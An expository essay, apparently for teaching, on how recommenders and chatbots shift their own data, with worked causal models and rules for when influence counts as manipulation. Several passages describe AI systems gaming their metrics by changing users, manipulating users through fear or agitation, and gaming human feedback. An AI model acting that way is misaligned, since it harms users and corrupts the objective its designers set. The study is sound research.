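# Observationally equivalent causal models with opposite verdicts on acceptable influence

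## Systems that change their own data, and the causal models that describe them

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs or actions. A distribution describes how often different kinds of data occur. For a news site, it might include how many visitors follow politics and how often those visitors click on a political headline. When a program chooses the headlines, its choices can alter both figures, and the program then keeps learning from an audience it has helped to form. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Some of these shifts are the whole purpose of the system, while others look like manipulation. Telling them apart often requires knowing what caused the change, and the same data may fit more than one causal account.

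Machine learning theory commonly assumes that every data point is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Engineers have long known that outside changes can break this assumption. For example, a crash predictor trained on summer driving will encounter snowy roads in winter, but it doesn't cause the snow. A self-induced shift is caused by the system itself. Researchers in the neighbouring field of performative prediction, which studies predictive models whose deployment changes later data, call such a shift endogenous. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of disease forecasts, which guide interventions that slow the spread of the disease.

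The shift can be a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, or a concept shift, in which that relation changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, illustrates both with hospital examples. A triage system may cause covariate shift by altering which patients arrive, although a given set of symptoms still points to the same conditions. A model that predicts readmission may cause concept shift by prompting staff to prevent it, so that patients with the same features no longer have the same outcome. A news site can undergo both at once. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, and may also change what a given reader wants to read next.

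Chatbots are a more recent case. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example in which 100 users of each of two models ask for help with a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the stronger model's drafts are far more often excellent, and users who receive an excellent draft come back with a difficult request. In the second round, the weaker model therefore receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the stronger model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. The weaker model now succeeds 83.3% of the time and the stronger one 72.2%, even though the stronger model does equally well on routine requests and more than twice as well on difficult ones. Conversely, a model can raise its score by steering users toward easier prompts, without improving on any prompt.

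### Why the means matter

The definition of a self-induced shift does not require the shift to be bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When the alarm works as intended, drivers brake and avoid the predicted crashes, so the driving data come to contain fewer crashes.

Their contrasting example is a news recommender, a program that picks which articles each visitor sees, scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise that score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict, for instance by driving away people whose tastes are hard to guess. The designers cared which method it used, but they specified only the score. For a news service, Krueger and colleagues regard the second method as a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it.

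They built a simulation to show how this could go. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raises a user's interest in that type of article, and users become more or less loyal to the site according to how well the top article suits them. The researchers then compared ordinary training with population-based training, a method that runs many copies of a learner in parallel and repeatedly overwrites the worst performers with copies of the best. Population-based training reached higher accuracy sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Since the researchers wrote the drift into the environment themselves, the simulation is no evidence about how strongly real readers respond to real feeds. What it does show is that a change of training method can speed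 up the drift while the score, accuracy, simply looks better. (Krueger and colleagues also tested a countermeasure, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment.)

According to Krueger and colleagues, the alarm differs from the recommender because it changes its data in a way that serves the goal of fewer collisions, while the recommender's manipulation works against the goal of predicting the interests its users already have. They add in a footnote that they do not want to prevent changes in preference that occur "naturally", as when people respond to good arguments or evidence. But a predictor's accuracy might rise by the same amount whether readers become easier to predict because a run of well-argued articles has settled their opinions or because a run of alarming ones has frightened them. Anyone who accepts the first change and objects to the second is objecting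 to how the readers were influenced.

A designer also cannot avoid the question by forbidding influence altogether. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that any recommender policy will have some influence on what its users prefer, so choosing a policy includes choosing how to influence them. The usual engagement metrics don't help with this choice. They assign no value to changes in preference, good or bad, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

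### A running case: policy, agitation, clicks

Suppose a platform has an old recommender policy and a new one. Let A be the policy a user receives (0 for old, 1 for new), M whether the user is agitated (1) or calm (0), and Y whether the user clicks (1) or does not (0). The new policy might raise clicks by offering articles that suit people better. It might also raise them by making people angry or anxious, so that they click on things they would otherwise have passed over.

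Real feeds give some reason to take both possibilities seriously. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse chronological feed. Among political tweets, the engagement-based ranking raised readers' anger by 0.37 standard deviations, and readers got less value from the tweets it chose. Across all tweets, however, users rated its selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations.

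To describe how A, M and Y might hang together, researchers use structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved noise. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, sets out the theory. For the running case one such model is:

A = the result of a coin toss

M = f(A, N_M)

Y = g(A, M, N_Y)

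N_M stands for everything else that affects whether a user is agitated, such as temperament or a bad day at work, and N_Y stands for everything else that affects whether they click. The functions f and g can take any form. We assume for now that N_M and N_Y are independent of each other and of the coin toss.

Unlike the equations of school algebra, these equations have a direction, in which the right-hand side determines the left. In Pearl's example, an equation that gives the severity of a symptom in terms of the severity of the disease can be rearranged to give the severity of the disease in terms of that of the symptom, which could mislead a careless reader into thinking that symptoms cause diseases. A causal graph removes the ambiguity with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph for the three equations above has the arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y.

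Two causal paths therefore lead from the policy to the click. One passes through agitation (A → M → Y), which makes M a mediator, a variable that lies on a path from an action to its outcome. The other is the arrow A → Y, which is direct only in the sense that it avoids M. It covers every other way the policy affects clicking, including through better-chosen articles. Such a path, or the variable on it, is called a channel.

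An arrow in a graph means that one variable may influence another, though the strength of that influence could be zero. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim because it rules the influence out. Omitting M → Y, for example, means assuming that agitation has no effect on clicking, so a user upset by the new policy would have been just as likely to click if calm.

The graph and equations also determine the effect of an intervention, written do(X=x), which sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides its usual causes. To model an intervention, one replaces the equation for that variable with the constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(M=0), the second line of the model becomes M = 0, so every user stays calm regardless of which policy they receive or what sort of day they have had. The resulting click rate, P(Y=1 | do(M=0)), can differ from P(Y=1 | M=0), the click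 rate among users who happened to be calm, because those users may not be representative of all users.

A medical case that Krueger and colleagues cite shows what can go wrong when someone confuses the two. A predictive model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients, because asthmatics had been receiving more aggressive care. A hospital that responded to the prediction by treating them less aggressively would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

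### Hidden common causes

The independence of N_M and N_Y is a strong assumption. People who follow politics closely may be both quicker to anger and more likely to click. If the platform has not measured this interest in politics, it is a hidden common cause, U, of the measured variables M and Y. U enters both equations, M = f(A, U, N_M) and Y = g(A, M, U, N_Y), and adds the arrows U → M and U → Y to the graph. Pearl usually draws this kind of dependence as a dashed double-headed arrow.

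U can produce a link between agitation and clicking where neither causes the other. It also makes it unreliable to check for the direct channel by comparing calm users under the old policy with calm users under the new one. Pearl explains the problem with a graph that, in the letters of the running case, is A → M ← U → Y. In that graph the policy has no effect on clicks. Suppose the new policy agitates mainly the people who follow politics, many of whom were calm under the old policy. The people who remain calm are those with little interest in politics, who click less. The click rate among calm users therefore falls, and an analyst could easily mistake the fall for a direct effect of the policy, although no individual's clicking has changed. Holding everyone calm by intervention would avoid this error, which can arise when the analyst instead groups people by whether they turned out to be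 calm.

### The before-and-after record

Suppose the platform assigns the policy at random, by the coin toss in the first equation, and measures agitation and clicks for every user. This produces the before-and-after record, which is the joint distribution P(M,Y) under A=0 and under A=1. For each policy, the record gives the proportions of users who are calm and do not click, calm and click, agitated and do not click, and agitated and click. "Before" and "after" refer to the old and new policies, which may run at the same time.

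Random assignment does a great deal of work here. In a plain comparison of last month with this month, an election or a change of season could have raised both agitation and clicks. With a coin toss, such events fall on both groups alike, and so do differences of temperament or political interest. The coin has no causes in common with M or Y, so what the platform sees under each policy is what it would see if it imposed that policy on everyone:

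P(M,Y | A=a) = P(M,Y | do(A=a)), for a = 0 and a = 1.

We can therefore calculate the policy's total effects from the record. The total effect on clicks is P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0)), the difference between the two click rates, and the total effect on agitation is the corresponding difference for M. Suppose also that the platform has so many users that chance does not affect these proportions, and that it measures agitation without error. Any remaining uncertainty is then about causes, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

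Researchers have run experiments roughly like this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) came closer to the running case because they also measured emotion. They used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 participants, and one group saw more posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants in that group rated their anger about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than their control group did. They marked 5.46% of posts as favourites, against 4.48% in the control group,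 a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

That result is evidence against a large gain in engagement from a dose of this size, though Piccardi and colleagues allow that a bigger study might detect a small one. If it did, the cause would still be unclear, because the researchers changed which posts people saw, and those posts caused the anger. People might have favourited more posts because they were angry, or because they found the added posts more interesting, whether or not they were angry.

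The platform in the running case faces the same uncertainty even though its figures are perfect. Its record shows that the new policy raised both agitation and clicks, and because the platform assigned the policy (A) at random, we know the policy caused both increases. But the platform did not randomise agitation (M), so the experiment alone does not establish how much of the increase in clicks came through agitation, a quantity that causal theorists call a path-specific effect. The record also shows how agitation and clicking are associated under each policy. Is that enough to show whether clicks rose through agitation?

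## What makes an influence acceptable: a verdict about channels

We need an exact definition of "through" before we can tell whether clicks rose through agitation. We also need a reason to care, since the platform might reply that all clicks count the same, however they were produced.

We can treat the judgement as a function V that takes a causal model C, such as the three equations of the running case, and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". V sets the moral standard, which is which variables are off limits as channels and how much influence through them is too much. C contains the factual claims. In the running case, the forbidden variable will be agitation. Two people who agree on V can still reach opposite verdicts on the same platform, because one believes that agitation drives clicks and the other does not.

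### Definitions of manipulation that turn on process

Researchers often define manipulation by how it works rather than by what it achieves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion can lead to the same belief, but it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reasons a person can consciously evaluate and influence that is often covert and bypasses deliberation. The distinction is harder to apply, and researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety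 Report 2026*.

European law combines process with outcome. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
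- Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. In a causal graph, this is the path technique → impaired decision → behaviour → harm. Harm that arises by another route, such as depression brought on by events in a user's private life that the provider could not have foreseen, does not count. The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, are not binding. According to its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation is left to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

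The Act's ban requires a forbidden technique as well as harm, although Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

### Four ways to make the verdict exact

These definitions need notation to be precise enough to compute. M(a) is a user's agitation under policy a, and Y(a,m) is whether that user would click if the policy were set to a and agitation to m. Y(a) is short for Y(a,M(a)), whether the user would click when agitation is at the level policy a produces. E[...] is the average over all users, so E[Y(a)] is the click rate under policy a.

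Under the crudest version, a path rule, the influence is unacceptable if the graph contains a directed path from the action to the outcome through the forbidden variable, here A → M → Y. An analyst needs only the graph to apply it. But an arrow can stand for an influence of zero, and even two strong arrows don't guarantee that A affects Y through M. Suppose the new policy agitates only newcomers, while agitation makes only long-standing users click. Both arrows belong in the graph, yet the policy doesn't make any user click by agitating them.

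A controlled-effect rule brings in numbers. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the policy with everyone's agitation fixed at the same level m:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1,m)] − E[Y(0,m)]

Under this rule, the influence is unacceptable if fixing agitation changes the policy's effect, so that CDE(m) differs from the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. A policy can fail this test even if it agitates nobody. Suppose half of all users are agitated under either policy, and the new policy raises the click rate by 2 percentage points among calm users and by 10 among agitated ones. The total effect is 6 points, but the effect with everyone calm is 2. These differ because agitated users respond more strongly to the new articles, even though the policy did not agitate them.

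*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) identified the underlying difficulty. Holding agitation constant blocks the path through agitation and leaves the direct effect, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct arrow A → Y while leaving the path through agitation open. Pearl's solution relies on a quantity that mixes the two policies, Y(1,M(0)).

In words, Y(1,M(0)) is what a user would do on the new feed if they were exactly as calm or agitated as they would have been on the old one. A user whom the new feed would have angered sees the new articles without the anger. A user who was going to have a bad day anyway still has it. This differs from do(M=0), which calms everybody. The natural direct and indirect effects are then:

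NDE = E[Y(1,M(0))] − E[Y(0,M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0,M(1))] − E[Y(0,M(0))]

The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the feed while each user's agitation stays as it was under the old feed. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes it as the effect of A on Y with the arrow A → M deactivated. The natural indirect effect is the effect of keeping the old feed but giving each user the agitation that the new feed would have produced. Pearl gave the natural direct effect its name, but the idea is older. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined the same effect in 1992 and called it "pure". A typical use is to ask how much of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure.

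Pearl's general definition covers graphs with many paths. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate it: the new value of the action travels only along the chosen arrows, and every other arrow carries the value it would have had under the baseline. The result is the path-specific effect. For A → M → Y it equals the natural indirect effect. A path-specific rule makes the influence unacceptable if this effect is non-zero, or if it exceeds some threshold. A threshold of zero is severe, since almost any feed will annoy someone into clicking. An average can also hide things. If agitation drives as many people away as it draws in, the average effect is zero, and a critic who minds both would have to count the users whose behaviour changed. (No user can be on both feeds at once, so whether any experiment can measure these effects is a separate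 problem.)

The last version, an incentive rule, concerns what the system stands to gain. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses causal graphs in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the utility it maximises. The paper first removes links that carry useless information. An agent can then have an incentive to intervene on any variable with a causal path to its utility, even one it has no power over. Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over agitation if setting agitation to the value another action would have produced would change the agent's expected reward under its best policy.

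If the reward is clicks and the new policy earns more of them, this condition becomes E[Y(1,M(0))] ≠ E[Y(1,M(1))]. It closely resembles the path-specific rule but compares outcomes on the new feed instead of the old one, which can reverse the verdict. Suppose 20% of users are agitated under the old policy and 60% under the new. On the old feed, calm and agitated users both click 10% of the time, because it has nothing inflammatory for agitated users to click on. On the new feed, calm users click 15% of the time and agitated users 35%. With independent noise terms, the effects are as follows.

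| Effect on the click rate | Formula | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | 27 − 10 = 17 |
| Controlled direct, everyone calm | E[Y(1,0)] − E[Y(0,0)] | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Controlled direct, everyone agitated | E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(0,1)] | 35 − 10 = 25 |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1,M(0))] − E[Y(0,M(0))] | 19 − 10 = 9 |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(0,M(1))] − E[Y(0,M(0))] | 10 − 10 = 0 |
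| Indirect, measured on the new feed | E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(1,M(0))] | 27 − 19 = 8 |

The new policy is acceptable under the path-specific rule, even with a threshold of zero, but not under the other three rules. The path-specific rule uses the indirect effect on the old feed, which is zero because agitation alone would have produced no extra clicks there. But the new feed both makes people angry and supplies what angry people click on. A critic who objects to that combination should measure the indirect effect on the new feed, where it is 8 points. The two indirect effects are equal whenever agitation adds the same amount to clicking under both policies.

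Having an incentive to influence a variable is also different from influencing it. The definition concerns optimal policies, so a badly trained recommender may have an incentive to agitate people but never discover how. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent without the incentive may still affect the forbidden variable as a side effect of doing something else.

### Hard cases

Side effects are a problem for all four rules. Suppose the new policy upsets people, but being upset does not affect whether they click, and better-chosen articles account for the whole rise in clicks. The graph then has no arrow M → Y, and the policy is acceptable under every rule above because agitation is a by-product rather than a means, even though users are just as upset as they would be if agitation drove the clicks. The feed experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which anger rose but favourites did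 not detectably rise, may have been a case like this.

Farquhar and colleagues think it might be safe to tolerate by-products when the state they affect is "stable", meaning that influence nobody is aiming at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. However, they acknowledge that nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable. Anger seems less stable, since it takes little precision to make someone angry.

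The European Commission makes a similar allowance. A system's incidental manipulative behaviour does not count as a purposefully manipulative technique if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against reasonably likely significant harm. But "purposefully" does not require human intent, so a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming the human feedback it trains on, can still fall under the ban. Anyone who objects to agitation even as a by-product can count it as a bad outcome and read the policy's effect on it from the randomised record, without tracing a causal path.

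A message can also work through two channels at once. Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "Anyone with your eye for value will notice that this fund charges half the usual fee." The user learns about the fee, feels flattered, and invests. If either the fact or the flattery would have been enough, adding flattery alone to a baseline of no message produces the investment, so the path-specific effect through flattery is the entire effect. Yet removing the flattery from the actual message changes nothing. If the user needed both, adding flattery alone does nothing, while removing it from the actual message prevents the investment. So even someone who knows every equation in the causal model must choose which comparison to make. Removing the flattery from the actual message shows whether the user would have invested on the facts alone.

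Legitimate persuasion and manipulation are difficult to separate outside a worked example. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro while it argued for one side of a question. The rest read static cards. The researchers labelled changes in belief and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because both legitimate persuasion and manipulation could have contributed. They also used a language model to search the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Such cues appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The two conditions did not differ significantly in how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed. Across the studies, the frequency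 of cues did not consistently predict success. Finding a forbidden technique in a message is therefore weak evidence that the message influenced the reader through a forbidden channel, since someone can read an appeal to fear, ignore it, and change their mind because of the facts beside it.

Belief poses a different problem because good and bad influence both pass through it. Sound evidence that a fund is safe and a lie to the same effect both follow the path message → belief → investment. A rule that treats belief as a single channel must therefore either forbid teaching or allow deception. One remedy is to model each route into the belief as a separate variable, such as evidence the user has weighed and false statements the user has accepted. The definitions of manipulation above call for this kind of detail, but a researcher would then have to measure whether a message engaged or bypassed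 the user's deliberation, which is much harder than asking what the user believes.

Farquhar and colleagues instead treat beliefs and preferences as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their proposed training method, path-specific objectives, aims to remove any incentive to influence them, for good or ill. This avoids deciding which beliefs are desirable, but a system trained this way has no incentive to correct a user's false belief to produce a better result, even when it could do so with honest evidence.

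A forbidden channel can sometimes help the person, as in the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. If subliminal influence is the forbidden variable and the technique works, the chatbot fails all four rules. But it falls outside the EU ban, because the temporary discomfort of quitting is not significant harm and the health benefits outweigh it. Akbulut and colleagues would say that such a technique always does "process harm", by failing to respect the person's deliberation, and may also do "outcome harm". *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) first identifies whether an influence is manipulation and then evaluates whether it is wrong, partly by whether it benefits the user.

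Whether a channel is acceptable can also depend on consent, which is a further variable in the model. In another of the Commission's examples, a language-learning system openly uses subliminal techniques with its users' free and informed consent, and is not manipulative. A smoker who signs up for subliminal therapy and one who receives it unknowingly may quit by the same psychological route, but only the second has much reason to object.

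### If only outcomes matter

The smoking case raises a broader objection, that channels never matter in themselves. On this view, we should judge an influence only by whether it leaves people healthier, better informed or more content.

An objector of this kind has a real way out of the problem of observationally equivalent models. Let W be the full list of outcomes that matter. A purely outcome-based verdict has the form

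V(C) = h(P(W | do(A=0)), P(W | do(A=1))),

where h is any rule for comparing the two distributions. If the platform assigns the policy at random and measures everything in W, it can read both distributions from its data. Every model that fits those data supplies h with the same two inputs, and so receives the same verdict. Two models may disagree completely about whether agitation caused the clicks, and it makes no difference.

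This solution requires measuring every outcome that matters. Clicks and agitation are easy to list, but someone who cares about users' long-term welfare also needs data on that. Without it, two models can make the same predictions for every measured quantity but different predictions about welfare, and the verdict again depends on which model is right.

It also works only for verdicts that compare populations rather than individuals. Suppose half of the users are content under the old policy and half under the new. The new policy may have changed nobody's mood, or it may have made every contented user miserable and every miserable user content. The proportions are the same in both cases, so an objector who cares only about how many people are content can ignore the difference, but one who cares about how many people the policy made worse off needs a number that the record does not contain.

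The objector also cannot account for manipulation by adding "was manipulated" to the list of outcomes. If that phrase means that someone clicked because of agitation the policy caused, it is still a claim about a channel.

One reason to judge the process anyway is respect for the person. The Commission describes the EU ban as protecting people from systems that reduce them to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". Someone can reasonably resent being tricked into a decision, even one that turned out well. A strict consequentialist will reject this reason, and no fact about the causal model will settle the disagreement.

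Other reasons should carry weight even with a consequentialist. Before a product's release, its effects on the public haven't happened yet, but Akbulut and colleagues note that a developer can already reliably observe the model's behaviour. They also hoped that manipulative behaviour might give early warning of manipulative effects, though their own finding about the frequency of cues counts against relying on it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that some outcomes cannot be scored. There may be no defensible ranking of users' political views, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. Even then, a platform's designers can decide that it will not profit from changing those views.

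### What a forbidden channel can cost

Forbidding a channel has drawbacks, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows for algorithmic fairness rules that constrain decisions in causal terms. In the paper's main example, a college admits applicants on the basis of race and a test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the score. A committee might accept the influence of race through preparation but reject the path race → opportunities → test score → decision, on the grounds that it reflects access to test coaching. "Path-specific fairness" then requires that changing an applicant's race along the rejected path alone would not change the average decision. This requirement is very close to the path-specific rule above, with a threshold of zero.

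The researchers considered a family of decision makers who all want more graduates and, to varying degrees, more diversity. They proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, which means that there is another policy within the same admissions budget that every member of the family prefers. "Almost every" is used in a technical sense, meaning that the exceptions are as rare as the points of a square that lie on one particular line. They proved the same for two other causal definitions of fairness. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, each definition they tested led to fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could otherwise have had.

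In that example, path-specific fairness requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. The applicant with the best chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average among the applicants this person might have been, had race been different along the rejected path. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. Since a change of race could lead to any test score, the argument applies to the whole pool. The result has exceptions. For instance, if changing race shifted every score by the same constant, the college could satisfy the constraint by setting different cut-offs for the two groups.

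The theorems themselves do not apply to agitation and clicks. They concern the effect of a personal characteristic on a decision, whereas the running case concerns the effect of a policy on a person and has neither protected groups nor a limited number of places. "Every stakeholder" also covers only stakeholders whose preferences are over graduation and diversity. This excludes an applicant who cares about a fair procedure for its own sake, and a user who would rather not be agitated, whatever the benefits.

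Banning a channel can still make everyone worse off, judged by outcomes, because it may rule out a policy whose outcomes everyone prefers. This could happen with the stop-smoking chatbot, which leaves the user healthier and its maker satisfied. It need not happen with a feed that raises clicks by making people miserable, since the users do better under the ban even if the platform does worse.

Nilforoshan and colleagues favour dropping such constraints, choosing the policy with the best expected consequences, and including any preference for diversity in the objective. They concede that estimating those consequences and finding out what people want are both hard in practice. Finding out what people want is even harder with a recommender, because it can change the preferences that its designers would consult.

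## One set of figures, three causal models

Suppose everyone agrees that the platform in the running case must not raise clicks through agitation. The platform still has to find out whether its new policy does this. For each visit, it records whether the user became agitated at any point and whether they clicked on an article. The figures before and after the policy change, again from random assignment and free of chance variation, are as follows.

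| Policy | Calm, no click | Calm, click | Agitated, no click | Agitated, click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| New | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Agitation rises from 20% of users under the old policy to 60% under the new one. Agitated users click more often than calm ones, at 50% against 10% under the old policy and 70% against 20% under the new. Adding the contributions of calm and agitated users, in that order, gives an overall click rate of 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 under the old policy and 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50 under the new one, a rise of 32 percentage points.

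At least three causal models produce exactly the figures in the table. In one, most of the rise in clicks came through agitation, while in the other two none of it did. The figures alone therefore don't show that the new policy gets its clicks by upsetting people, though an analyst might well conclude that it does. That conclusion would fit earlier research. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of posts designed to provoke anger, cites a series of findings that anger and moral outrage are strongly associated with online engagement.

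### Model 1: agitation drives clicks

Model 1 is the one the analyst has in mind. An upsetting headline makes a user angry, and the anger makes them click. Its graph is the original one for the running case, with arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses a similar graph for a content recommender, with the user's opinions in place of agitation.

The old policy agitates 20% of users and the new one 60%. Under the old policy, a calm user clicks with probability 0.1 and an agitated user with probability 0.5. Under the new policy, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. To write this as a structural causal model, let N_M and N_Y be independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

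M = 1 if N_M < 0.2 + 0.4A, and 0 otherwise

Y = 1 if N_Y < 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.4M + 0.1AM, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the probability of each mood by the probability of clicking or not clicking in that mood gives all eight cells, in the order of the table:

Old: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72; 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08; 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10; 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

New: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32; 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08; 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18; 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

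To find out how much of the rise came through agitation, we need the click rate on the new feed if each user were only as agitated as they would have been on the old one. In that case 80% of users would be calm and click 20% of the time, while 20% would be agitated and click 70% of the time:

E[Y(1,M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30

This step assumes that N_M and N_Y are independent. If they weren't, the people who get agitated even on the old feed might be unusually likely to click, and the 70% figure, an average over everyone agitated on the new feed, might not apply to them.

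The new policy would therefore have raised the click rate from 0.18 to 0.30 without any extra agitation. Agitation accounts for the rest of the rise, 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The new policy agitates an additional 40% of users, and agitation raises a user's chance of clicking on the new feed by 50 percentage points, which also gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. So in Model 1, 20 of the 32 percentage points came through agitation.

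The indirect effect is smaller on the old feed. If users saw the old articles but were as agitated as the new feed would make them, the click rate would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34, which is 0.16 above the old rate. This is less than the 0.20 on the new feed because agitation adds only 40 points to the chance of clicking on the old feed. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, and the indirect effect of going back from the new policy to the old is −0.20, so the total is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. Adding 0.12 to the old-feed figure of 0.16 would fall 4 points short of this total. With either baseline, the new policy raises clicks through agitation and breaks the rule.

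### Model 2: clicking causes agitation

In Model 2, people click first and get upset afterwards. Suppose the new policy is better at finding news that matters to each user, such as a plan to close the local hospital. People click because the story concerns them, and what they read upsets them. The graph has arrows A → Y and Y → M, plus A → M because some headlines upset even people who don't click.

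Users click with probability 0.18 under the old policy and 0.50 under the new. Under the old policy, agitation affects 10/82 of those who don't click (about 12%) and 10/18 of those who do (about 56%). Under the new policy, it affects 36% and 84%. Multiplying the probability of clicking or not clicking by the probability of each mood that follows gives the same eight cells:

Old: 0.82 × 72/82 = 0.72; 0.18 × 8/18 = 0.08; 0.82 × 10/82 = 0.10; 0.18 × 10/18 = 0.10

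New: 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.32; 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.08; 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.18; 0.50 × 0.84 = 0.42

The equation for clicks is now Y = g(A, N_Y), which doesn't contain M, so returning each user's agitation to its old level would not change whether they click. E[Y(1,M(0))] is 0.50, the same as the actual click rate on the new feed, and the amount that came through agitation is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

Agitation still triples, so a critic who objects to it even as a by-product has as much to object to as in Model 1. Assuming the noise terms are independent, if people on the new feed clicked only as often as on the old one, about 45% of them (0.82 × 0.36 + 0.18 × 0.84) would be agitated instead of 60%. The extra clicks therefore account for about 15 points of the 40-point rise in agitation. But the rule forbids using agitation to produce clicks, and in Model 2 clicking produces agitation.

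If the platform had logged when each user became agitated, it might be able to rule out Model 2, but timing alone would not rule out Model 3.

### Model 3: a hidden disposition affects both

In Model 3, agitation and clicking have no effect on each other. A hidden common cause U, such as a close interest in politics, determines how a person responds to each feed. The arrows are A → M, A → Y, U → M and U → Y.

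We can build such a model by giving every user two hidden labels, one for each feed. Each label is one of the four combinations in the table, such as "agitated, click". We draw the old feed's label using the probabilities in the old row, and the new feed's label using those in the new row. When the coin toss assigns a user to a feed, the user has the mood and clicking behaviour on that feed's label, so the model reproduces the record.

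The record doesn't determine how the two labels go together. We could draw them independently, or we could link them so that there are only six types of user:

| On the old feed | On the new feed | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, no click | Calm, no click | 0.32 |
| Calm, click | Calm, click | 0.08 |
| Agitated, no click | Agitated, no click | 0.10 |
| Agitated, click | Agitated, click | 0.10 |
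| Calm, no click | Agitated, no click | 0.08 |
| Calm, no click | Agitated, click | 0.32 |

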